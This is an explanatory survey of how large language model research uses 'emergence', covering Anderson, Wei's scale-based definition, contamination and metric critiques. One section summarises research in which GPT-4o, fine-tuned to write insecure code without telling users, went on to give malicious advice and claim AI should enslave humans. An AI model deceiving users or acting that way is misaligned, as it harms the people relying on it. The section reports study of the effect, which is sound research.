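# Critiques of how large language model research uses the word "emergence"

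## What emergence means in science, and how the word reached language models

Emergence is a term from philosophy and the sciences for cases in which a system of many parts has properties that the parts lack. Temperature is a common example, because a gas has one but a single molecule does not. Since about 2021, researchers have also applied the word to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Researchers may call an ability "emergent" because nobody trained the model for it, because nobody expected it, or because large models have it and small ones don't. Critics, who count at least four such senses, object that researchers use the word loosely and that it suggests more about language models than the evidence supports.

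### A fluid and its molecules

Water in a pipe consists of an enormous number of molecules. In principle, one could predict its motion from the position and momentum of every molecule by calculating all the collisions. Engineers instead divide the pipe into small volumes, each large enough to hold a great many molecules, and work with averages over each volume, such as density, pressure and flow velocity. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones that still predict what the system does is called *coarse-graining*. It discards nearly all information about the molecules, but it works because engineers have equations for calculating later pressures and velocities from the present ones without referring to molecules. A self-contained set of laws for the summary variables, such as fluid dynamics, is called an *effective theory*.

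The physicist Sean Carroll and a student, Achyuth Parola, turn this into an exact condition. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, compare two routes from the molecules now to the fluid a moment later. One can average first and then apply the fluid equations, or let the molecules move first and average afterwards. If both routes end in the same place, the fluid theory emerges from the molecular one. Write *a* for the detailed state, Φ for the averaging, and E for the law that carries a state forward in time at each level. The condition is then

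Φ(E_micro(*a*)) = E_macro(Φ(*a*)).

The match may be approximate and may hold only in some range of conditions. Temperature, for example, is precise only when there are many particles. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives its relative fluctuation as roughly 1/√N for N particles, which is about ten per cent for a hundred molecules and about three parts in a trillion for 10²³.

Most ways of discarding information about a system leave too little to predict its behaviour. One can predict the Earth's path around the Sun from the position and momentum of its centre of mass, ignoring the state of every particle in it, but Carroll and Parola point out that an arbitrary subset of the particle data would be useless. So when scientists call something emergent in this complexity-science sense, they make the substantial claim that one can predict the system's behaviour from a few higher-level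 variables without tracking its parts. The behaviour need not appear suddenly or surprise anyone.

Philosophers call emergence weak when the higher-level facts follow in principle from the lower-level ones, as they do for fluids, and strong when they do not and something new enters at the higher level. Strong emergence comes up mostly in debates about consciousness. Carroll and Parola object that it would require electrons in a brain to violate the physics that describes them everywhere else.

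### Anderson's argument

For the idea of emergence, machine-learning researchers cite *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), an essay by the condensed-matter physicist Philip Anderson. He argued against the view that only particle physicists and a few others do fundamental science, since everything else obeys the laws they discover. Anderson agreed that everything else obeys those laws, but he rejected the further claim, which he called the "constructionist" hypothesis, that someone who knew the laws could start from them and reconstruct the rest of the world.

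Anderson makes his argument by comparing molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a pyramid, with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. The laws of quantum mechanics are symmetric between the pyramid and its mirror image, and any state that does not change in time must share that symmetry. Ammonia meets this requirement by turning inside out about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate, and phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, does not flip at any measurable rate. A sugar molecule made by a living organism has about forty atoms and keeps its handedness permanently. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but a chemist has to treat the sugar's handedness as a fixed property, an idea that nobody would get from the symmetric laws alone. Anderson calls this broken symmetry and also finds it in crystals, magnets and superconductors.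 Physicists took thirty years to explain superconductivity after they had all the laws they needed to do so.

"Different" in Anderson's title therefore refers to the description as much as to the behaviour. At each level, he wrote, "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary". The word "emergence" does not appear in the essay. Near the end, Anderson credits Marx with the observation that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. Machine learning researchers later took roughly this idea from him, without the accompanying discussion of molecules and broken symmetry. On his podcast in November 2024, Carroll said he suspected that many people who invoke the essay have read only its title.

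### An old dispute about the word

The term "emergence" had no settled meaning when machine learning adopted it. Rizi traces it to the nineteenth century, when John Stuart Mill contrasted "mechanical" effects, which add up, with "chemical" ones, which are qualitatively new, and G. H. Lewes coined "emergent" for the chemical kind. In 2005, the survey *Types and Forms of Emergence* called emergence "an ambiguous word" before giving its definitions.

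Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, bluntly criticized the term in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*. He argued that "emergence" satisfies people's curiosity about intelligence without explaining it, because learning that intelligence emerges from neurons doesn't let them predict anything new about minds. He also argued that the usual definition, on which a whole has properties that arise from the interaction of its parts, fits everything larger than a quark.

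*The Reality of Emergence* (DragonGod, 2017), a pseudonymous reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that calling something emergent makes a modest but real claim. To call consciousness an emergent property of the brain is to assert that it depends on how neurons interact and that no single neuron is conscious to any degree, so a slightly conscious neuron would refute the claim. On this view, the word works like "recursive" applied to an algorithm, from which a programmer learns what kind of procedure to look for but not the details. A commenter, gjm, answered that the definition is too broad. A human brain weighs more than a kilogram and no neuron does, so weighing more than a kilogram would also be emergent. Requiring the new property to be "radically novel" would exclude such trivial cases, but that phrase is as unclear as the word it is supposed to define.

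DragonGod's reply shows that the word "emergence" has meaning, but not that it works as an explanation, and DragonGod claims only a "skeletal" one. Coarse-graining answers Yudkowsky's criticism better, because anyone who claims it must identify the summary variables and show that they can be used to make predictions.

On his podcast page, Carroll notes "a tendency for definitions of emergence to rely on vague or subjective criteria", and his paper with Parola lists the usual ones: that emergent properties are unexpected, surprising, or impossible to derive from the parts. But observers differ in what surprises them, and someone may later derive a property that nobody has derived yet. Carroll and Parola propose a criterion that does not depend on the observer, the length of the shortest rule that turns the detailed state into the summary one. For a fluid the rule is short, because mass density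 is the number of particles per unit volume times the mass of each. The rule is long for a "glider" in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and there is hardly a shorter way to define it than to list its cells. Long rules tend to go with behaviour that people find surprising, although Carroll and Parola admit that the difference is a matter of degree. They say they are not trying to settle what "emergent" ought to mean, but the problems with the usual criteria show that surprise was a weak test of emergence well before anyone applied it to a language model.

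### From magnets to language models

Neural networks and emergence first met in physics, in work that kept the older meaning largely intact. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether a large collection of simple units could act as a memory without anyone designing a circuit for it, much as atoms jointly produce magnetic domains or a fluid produces vortices. Each of his units is either on or off. At random moments a unit adds up the signals from the units connected to it, weighted by the strength of each connection, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Hopfield set the strengths by a simple formula from the patterns he wanted to store. When the connection between any two units is equally strong in both directions, the quantity

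E = −½ Σ T_ij V_i V_j

can only fall as the units switch, where V is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, and T is the strength of a connection. The network must therefore come to rest somewhere, and the resting places are mostly the stored patterns. Given a fragment of a pattern, it fills in the remainder.

The same formula describes a standard model of a magnet, so the comparison with physics has a mathematical basis. The network's behaviour can also be described at a higher level, without following each unit. In simulations with thirty units and five stored patterns, Hopfield found that the network settled on the nearest pattern more than 90 per cent of the time if it started with no more than five units out of place, and about 20 per cent of the time with twelve out of place. The distance to the nearest pattern therefore predicts much of the outcome. Hopfield also reported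 that the collective behaviour depended only weakly on the details of the model.

The word's current use for language models starts instead with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A model's size is usually given in parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion, and its predecessor GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call supplying the examples few-shot prompting. The paper that introduced GPT-3 did not describe any of this as emergent. According to *Let's Talk About Emergence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the letters "emerge" do not occur in it.

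Other researchers applied the word to GPT-3 in 2021. In August, Rishi Bommasani and a large group of colleagues called the model's in-context learning emergent in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, because nobody had specifically trained for it or anticipated it. This use combines the training-based sense of the word with surprise. According to *Let's Talk About Emergence*, the claim also rested on a comparison with the smaller GPT-2, which lacked the ability. A month later, Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors wrote of "spontaneously emergent capabilities" in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, citing the GPT-3 paper as part of their evidence.

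One of those co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt, made the link to Anderson in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), which opens with *More Is Different* and defines emergence as qualitative change that arises from quantitative increases in scale. He reserves "phase transition" for sharp changes, so on his definition an emergent change may be gradual. His main example from language models is few-shot translation, where GPT-3's score on a standard measure of translation quality rose from 5 to 25 between versions with 100 million and 400 million parameters. He calls few-shot learning unexpected, found only at large scale, and never explicitly trained for, so he applies three criteria to the same case. Another of his examples is the fall in the price of computer storage during the 1980s, which made it practical to build translation systems from data instead of hand-written rules.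 More storage certainly led to different research, but the change was in the practice of a research field, and it is hard to identify a system whose parts anyone has coarse-grained.

Most later authors quote the definition that Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues published the same year in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They acknowledge that people use "emergence" informally and in many ways. They begin with a general definition that they adapt from Steinhardt and trace to Anderson: emergence is when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". For language models, they narrow this to a scale-based sense, in which an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is ...".

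"Smaller" and "larger" refer here to scale, which covers the number of parameters, the quantity of training data and the amount of computation spent on training. Many developers train every size in a family of models on the same quantity of data, so parameters and computation usually grow together. But Google DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier Gopher and took a similar amount of computation to train, and Wei and colleagues concede that no single number captures scale. They test for abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. On a benchmark of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the rise came at 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on the family of models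 and how its developers trained it, and Wei and colleagues warn against treating it as a fixed property of the ability.

The narrow definition leaves out the higher-level description that the general one includes. A physicist has two descriptions of the same body of water, and the claim of emergence is about how they fit together. Wei and colleagues have many separate models and apply one description to them all, the benchmark score. Their approach is broadly consistent with Anderson's essay, which also compares systems of different sizes, in his case molecules, and discusses sharp phase transitions. But his series ends with a molecule that chemists cannot describe properly without a new concept, while the series of language models ends with a higher percentage of correct answers. There may be a compact description of the large model, in which a few internal variables predict how it does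 arithmetic, but the definition does not require one. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) likewise describes the popular machine-learning usage as an empirical matter of scale with "no commitment about the internal mechanisms".

Taken alone, the narrow definition also means that gjm's example of weighing a kilogram again counts as emergent, since small brains do not weigh that much and large ones do. Excluding such cases requires the added claim that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models. Other researchers dispute that claim for many of the reported jumps.

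Wei and colleagues openly defined the term for their own purposes, but it kept its association with physics. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* introduces GPT-3's arithmetic to general readers as a case of the concept that Anderson's essay popularised. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell hold the word to a stricter standard and object that nearly all of this literature leaves out Anderson's point about effective theories. Language models have also become an example in scientific writing about emergence. Rizi, who wants to rescue the concept from vague overuse, presents language models that acquire arithmetic at sufficient scale as "a digital analogue" of temperature. He gives the formula for getting temperature, the summary variable, from the molecules, but gives no such formula for arithmetic.

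## Abilities nobody trained for: Rogers and Luccioni's sorting of the senses

Wei and colleagues defined emergence in terms of scale, but many researchers who call an ability emergent mean that nobody trained the model for it. In *Position* (2024), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face identified at least four competing definitions and cited an example of each.

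Rogers and Luccioni illustrate the training-based sense with Bommasani and colleagues' remark that nobody had trained GPT-3 for in-context learning or anticipated it. Deshpande and colleagues (2023) used the word for the opposite, a property that a model learns from the data used in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, on general text. They discussed emergence as evidence of "the advantages of pre-training". The other two definitions, from Wei and colleagues and from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), are based on scale. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities are intriguing because they appear suddenly and at unpredictable model sizes. Rogers and Luccioni doubt both definitions, partly because a larger model also has more capacity to learn whatever test-like material is in its training data.

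When "emergent" describes what a model has learned from its data, it means no more than "learned", the word Rogers and Luccioni would use instead. Every successful training run produces emergence in this sense, so there is nothing to test. In lecture slides, Rogers (2025) suggests that people could just say "machine learning".

### What "not explicitly trained for" can mean

The training-based sense makes a stronger claim, and it is common. Krakauer and colleagues list papers that apply it to understanding numbers, reasoning by analogy, legal reasoning and the formation of "world models", internal representations of how some part of the world works. The word "explicitly" causes a difficulty. During pre-training, developers explicitly train a model only to predict the next piece of text. But the text includes translated pages, and a model that predicts them well will have learned something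 about translation without being set that task. A model can therefore learn an ability from its pre-training data even though nobody explicitly trained it for that ability. The two definitions are opposites only if "not trained for" means that the data contained nothing to learn the ability from. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a usage that combines the two, in which every capability that develops implicitly during pre-training counts as emergent.

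Rogers and Luccioni divide the training-based sense of "emergence" in two. In the no-data sense, an ability is emergent if the model had no training data for it. In the unaware-developer sense, an ability is emergent if the developers did not knowingly train the model for it, even if the training data covered it.

Rogers and Luccioni use chess to illustrate the sense of "emergence" in which developers were unaware that the training data covered an ability. ChatGPT could produce chess moves that looked plausible, though many were illegal. The web contains a vast number of chess transcripts, so anyone training a model on web text should expect it to produce something like chess. In this sense of the term, they write, training language models is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

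The joke is a little unfair to Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote that nobody had anticipated in-context learning, not that nobody knew what was in the data. A developer may know that the data include many chess games and not know whether the model will learn to play legally from them. But the surprise is still a fact about the developer, so Carroll and Parola's objection to surprise as a criterion applies here too.

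The no-data reading does not depend on what anybody knew, but its exact requirements are unclear. Rogers's slides illustrate this with GPT-3's ability to translate French. She asks which of these the training data would have to lack for the ability to count as emergent: word lists, translated word lists, parallel texts (the same text in both languages), or any French at all. A model that translated French without training on any would be astonishing, and nobody has reported one. A model trained on French books but no parallel texts would have learned something that its data did not spell out, though the data would have contained plenty of evidence about French. The definition does not specify which of these is enough.

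### Test questions the model may have seen

Establishing that an ability is emergent in the no-data sense requires showing that nothing in the training text could have taught it. Outsiders cannot do this for commercial models such as ChatGPT, because the companies do not disclose the training data. Searching the public web is not enough, since the training data may include test questions that were never posted there. Rogers and Luccioni note that thousands of researchers had sent their trickiest test cases to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, and that OpenAI did not exclude such submissions from training by default until spring 2023.

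Contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in training data, is still a problem for models with open data. By 2024, a collaborative register of contaminated benchmarks had 375 entries. Reworded copies are harder to find than exact ones. Rogers and Luccioni cite Lewis and colleagues (2021), who found near-duplicates of about 30 per cent of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks. Lewis and colleagues searched only the benchmarks' own training sets, which are tiny compared with the text used to train a language model.

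Researchers often write new questions to try to avoid contamination. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues did this for GPT-4 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They checked their questions against public web data, tried variations, and concluded that the model had a very advanced theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. At least two later studies, by Sap and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues, came to the opposite conclusion. The disagreement shows that newly written questions can give a misleading result, though it does not prove that GPT-4 had seen similar ones. Rogers and Luccioni argue that researchers cannot tell how new a question is without a way to compare test and training data beyond exact matches.

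Later work supports Rogers and Luccioni on this point. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* argues in its March 2026 version that even after developers delete the original benchmark questions, the training data may still contain paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic text that point towards the answers. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports "semantic duplicates" of items from major reasoning benchmarks in the public training data of Olmo 3. These duplicates are worded differently from the test question but share its logical core, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

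The same paper reports that training on such duplicates can raise a model's accuracy even on questions from the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training set, while scores on related benchmarks mostly stay the same. The paper calls this shallow generalisation. Removing every duplicate of one question would therefore not be enough to meet the no-data reading, since the model might have learned how to answer it from duplicates of other questions in the benchmark.

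Rogers and Luccioni conclude that emergence, in the sense of abilities for which a model had no relevant training data, is "only a hypothesis (if not wishful thinking)". This is a good argument about the burden of proof, because nobody has shown for any of these abilities that the relevant data were absent. It does not establish how much of a given score comes from material in the training data.

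### In-context learning as a rival explanation

Rogers and Luccioni also cite evidence for more ordinary explanations of high scores. Liang and colleagues (2022) evaluated 30 models and found that the more accurate ones were also more likely to reproduce copyrighted text. McCoy and colleagues (2023) found that models' performance depends on how probable the output word sequences are in web text. Both findings suggest that familiarity with the data contributes to performance, but neither shows that it fully explains performance.

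Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* They tested 18 models, from four families by Berti and colleagues' description (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon), on 22 tasks. They wanted to separate what a model can do by itself from what it can do with the help of in-context learning, where it learns from worked examples in the prompt, or instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only marginally better than random guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which relies on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests formal knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that nearly all the supposedly emergent abilities came from in-context learning, and that instruction tuning mainly helps a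 model make better use of it.

Berti and colleagues consider the result dated and point to much stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science questions. They are right that the experiment no longer shows what language models can do, but a high score does not show where an ability came from. Developers also train models such as o3 with reinforcement learning, rewarding successful answers, which makes it harder to describe multi-step reasoning as something nobody trained for.

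Lu and colleagues' explanation traces other abilities back to in-context learning, which Bommasani and colleagues called emergent in 2021, so it still leaves one ability to explain. Rogers and Luccioni respond by citing Chan and colleagues (2022), whose results suggest that in-context learning arises only in models trained on sequences with a structure similar to the test sequences. If so, in-context learning also depends on the training data. But having seen text with the right structure is much less than having seen the task, so someone could accept this result and still find in-context learning remarkable.

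### Tracing outputs to training data

Lu and colleagues varied the prompts and did not search the training text. Rogers and Luccioni wrote in 2024 that the field lacked detailed studies, "or even a methodology", for relating a particular output to the amount and kinds of evidence in the training data. Researchers had begun to develop such methods on a small scale. *TRAK* (2023) reports a test on mT5, a multilingual language model. Researchers first fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset of abstracts. They then identify the facts it gets right only after this step and check whether a tracing method can find the abstracts that express them. The test works because the researchers know what they added. Pre-training data are far larger, and nobody has a version of the model from before it learned each fact.

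Influence functions, the classical approach, estimate how an output would change if a given example had been missing from the training data. They require inverting a matrix with a row and column for every parameter. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes this as intractable at the scale of its model and instead retrieves training passages similar in meaning to the output.

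*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to search everything that a model was trained on, though it too does not try to identify causes. The tool takes an answer from OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo series, and highlights long, unusual stretches that occur word for word in the model's training data. For the largest version, the data contain 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 3.2 billion documents. To make the search fast, the tool uses a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. The longest match for a passage from the answer must be next to where that passage would fall in the list, so the tool checks only the two neighbouring entries. It takes about four and a half seconds to process a typical answer.

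In one example, OLMo correctly solved a combinatorics problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The tool found one step of the solution, calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, verbatim in the data from the last stage of training. This match might make the answer seem less impressive, but the same line would appear in any solution that needed the number, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output.

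A failure to find a match is even weaker evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, most of which contained no renamed identifier. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a standard measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many documents.

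Newer methods look for sources that differ in wording. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models further on FakeWiki, a corpus that includes decoy documents on the right topic but with the crucial facts removed. The best existing method put 37.3 per cent of the correct sources in its top ten results, and theirs put 52.2 per cent there. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust the model slightly towards a piece of its own output, and slightly away from it, and see which training examples it then predicts better or worse. Their method outperformed earlier ones, but they still call finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem".

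A study by Wang and colleagues (2025), described by Berti and colleagues, comes closest to what Rogers and Luccioni asked for. It measures how closely the probabilities a model gives its outputs follow the frequency of related phrases in the training data. Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. The correlation grew with model size on trivia questions, exceeding 0.35 for the largest model, but shrank on school mathematics problems and translation. So the larger models relied more on phrase frequency when the answer was a fact in the corpus, and less when they had to work it out.

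In September 2025, Rogers was still telling students that no method went beyond "the obvious memorization". That claim is too strong after Wang and colleagues' study. Her main conclusion still holds, but for a different reason, which is that the tools can find evidence that a model learned something from particular texts but cannot show that no such texts exist. Even if a skill correlates only weakly with certain phrases, the model may have learned it from thousands of other passages.

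### Generalisation and Rogers's poll

Suppose a model correctly adds two long numbers whose sum appears nowhere in its training data. It cannot have copied the answer, so it has generalised, meaning that it used what it had learned to produce something new. But its training data included a great deal of arithmetic, so its ability to add is not emergent under the no-data reading, which requires an ability with no training data behind it.

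The example also shows that the standard is weak because its result depends on how the ability is described. The model had no examples of adding those two numbers, but it had a great many of addition. Almost any new output is emergent if one describes the ability narrowly enough, and hardly any is if one describes it broadly. Anyone who claims emergence on the no-data reading therefore has to specify the ability before looking for evidence of it in the data.

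This ambiguity affects how one reads a poll that Rogers conducted among 220 researchers and PhD students in natural language processing. According to her slides, most respondents equated emergence with generalisation, and most did not believe in it. In July 2024, Rogers had written on social media that the most common sense in her polls was "properties not backed by training data". The two descriptions agree if generalisation means going beyond the training data, which is how she uses the term in the University of Cambridge's notice for her talk *A sanity check on emergent properties*. But a model that adds two unfamiliar numbers goes beyond its training data even though it was trained on plenty of relevant examples. A respondent who rejected emergence might have doubted that models generalise much at all, or only that they do so without relevant examples.

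Rogers polled at least one audience live, inviting listeners to vote online before she made her case in *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties* (Rogers, 2023), a talk at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen in November 2023. People who come to a talk with that title may be more sceptical than their colleagues. If the 220 respondents came from such audiences, the poll is weak evidence about the field.

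A separate survey on the word "intelligence" suggests the same thing. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen, Rogers and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 researchers through mailing lists and social media. About 86 per cent chose generalisation, meaning success with new types of data and situations, as a criterion of intelligence, and 54 per cent said that current systems lacked it. The researchers responded between November 2024 and January 2025, and some might well answer differently now.

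### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have meanwhile kept coining terms with the word. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then also produced harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment". Berti and colleagues include this kind of effect, in which narrow tuning produces broad misalignment, in their survey of emergent harmful behaviour.

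Betley and colleagues use "emergent" in the training-based sense, with an element of surprise, and do not define it by model size. The fine-tuning examples contained only flawed code, and they present the wider misbehaviour as unexpected. The term does not imply that the model's training data lacked examples of such behaviour, since ordinary pre-training text contains plenty of villains and bad advice.

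The claim that nobody trained for the behaviour is also easier to check here than for most abilities. As in the fact-tracing test with mT5, the researchers know exactly what they added and can compare the model before and after. They can also change the examples and see what difference that makes. When Betley and colleagues altered the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. It therefore depended on the context in which the model learned to write the flawed code, as well as on the code itself.

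## Abilities that appear only in larger models: sudden jumps, metrics and formal definitions

GPT-3's arithmetic is the usual example of emergence in the scale-based sense. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters correctly add two three-digit numbers less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version succeeds 8 per cent of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 per cent.

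Someone who calls this ability emergent may mean that models below some size lack it, that it appears suddenly as models grow, or that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. These claims are separate. A sudden change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. A score that drifts up and down from one model size to the next is unpredictable but never jumps. A skill that small models lack may also develop gradually and predictably as models grow. The addition figures are good evidence that the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add. They are weaker evidence that the ability appeared suddenly, because the largest version has thirteen times as many parameters as the next largest, with no version in between to test.

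Ganguli and colleagues found the jump striking because language models otherwise improve regularly. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls so steadily with scale that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to small models and use it to forecast the loss of a large one. But the loss is an average over a wide range of text. Ganguli and colleagues compare it to a seasonal average, which is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

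### How a metric can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of the jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match metric gives credit only when all five are right, so the average score is p⁵. A more lenient metric counts the wrong tokens, so its average is 5(1 − p).

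| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The exact-match score gains 0.3 when p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and more than 0.4 when p rises half as much, from 0.8 to 0.95. The number of wrong tokens, by contrast, falls in proportion to the rise in p.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model with N parameters gets each token right with probability p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The exact-match score for an answer of L tokens is then p^L. Plotted against model size on a logarithmic scale, long answers have the same curve as single tokens, but shifted towards larger models. Small models therefore score close to zero on long answers, and a short test may not detect any ability. For example, a model with p = 0.5 has about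 an even chance of getting all 20 questions wrong on a test with five-token answers. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but their formula roughly reproduces the published curves.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that apparent jumps in ability can come from the choice of metric. In one of its three tests, models from the GPT-3 family multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact match, which gives credit only for fully correct answers, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match.

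Schaeffer and colleagues' second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on a list Wei had compiled appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model ranks the right option highest and none otherwise. The 92 per cent share is informative because BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to one task, rather than scoring nearly everything with these two. They also rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

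For the third test, they set out to create jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed threshold, an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared. They got similar results with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified a whole set correctly.

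The experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump, but not that one produced every reported jump. In the preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues conclude from their mathematical model that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics". In the published version, they soften this to say that the choice of metric can explain the observations, but they keep the stronger wording elsewhere. In both versions, they say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

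### Too few sizes, and what small models can learn

Rogers and Luccioni find the metric argument convincing but think the shortage of model sizes is a bigger problem. Developers commonly release models with around 13 billion, 70 billion and more than 150 billion parameters, and three sizes are too few to establish that a rise is sudden. Rogers and Luccioni expect that intermediate sizes would show a smooth transition.

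They also question whether small models really lack the abilities. They cite 2021 studies by Schick and Schütze and by Gao and colleagues, in which smaller models succeeded after further training on a few examples phrased as prompts. They concede that those models got a lot of help, such as reformatted inputs, but argue that large models' reported few-shot scores also depend on careful prompt selection. If a small model can acquire an ability with such help, its size alone does not explain why it lacked the ability before.

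Their remaining objection is that small and large models do differ, but for the mundane reason that larger models have more capacity to learn test-like text. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) have since examined how the extra capacity helps. They trained Olmo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with new tasks added at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. In a simpler system, the researchers saw small models begin to learn a rare task each time it came up, then lose it as updates for common tasks overwrote it. Larger models had room to keep what they had learned until the next example of the task.

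This supports Rogers and Luccioni's explanation, but it also means that the absence of an ability below some size is not just an illusion. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model may never learn some parts of a training mixture, even with unlimited data. Yet in their simpler system, the small models could represent every task. So the size at which an ability appears depends on how often the task occurs in the training data and what else the model has to learn.

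### Wei's replies

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), defends the concept against several of these criticisms. On metrics, he argues that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. Although 37 is closer than −2.591, he says that giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add. He also points to tasks where the jump remains under less strict metrics. In a BIG-Bench task that asks for transcription into the phonetic alphabet, even the curve for loss on the correct answer bends sharply at a certain scale.

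Wei accepts that performance might look smooth if researchers tested enough model sizes. He still finds it notable that performance stays flat up to some point and then rises, because nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. He says developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but that other behaviours are unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation.

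Rogers and Luccioni answer that this compares a planned forecast with an unplanned one. OpenAI knew in advance what it wanted to predict for GPT-4 and had optimised for predictable scaling, whereas nobody had done so for the BIG-Bench tasks. They are right that the contrast may reflect preparation as much as the abilities themselves, but preparation might still not have made the BIG-Bench tasks predictable. They also ask whether jumps caused by harsh metrics are evidence of anything special about language models, since Schaeffer and colleagues produced such jumps in a simple image network.

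Wei's reply about metrics justifies reporting exact-match scores, but not calling them unpredictable. In the five-token example, anyone who can forecast p can also forecast p to the fifth power. Wei recognises this possibility and says that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it could predict the exact-match score, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that any could.

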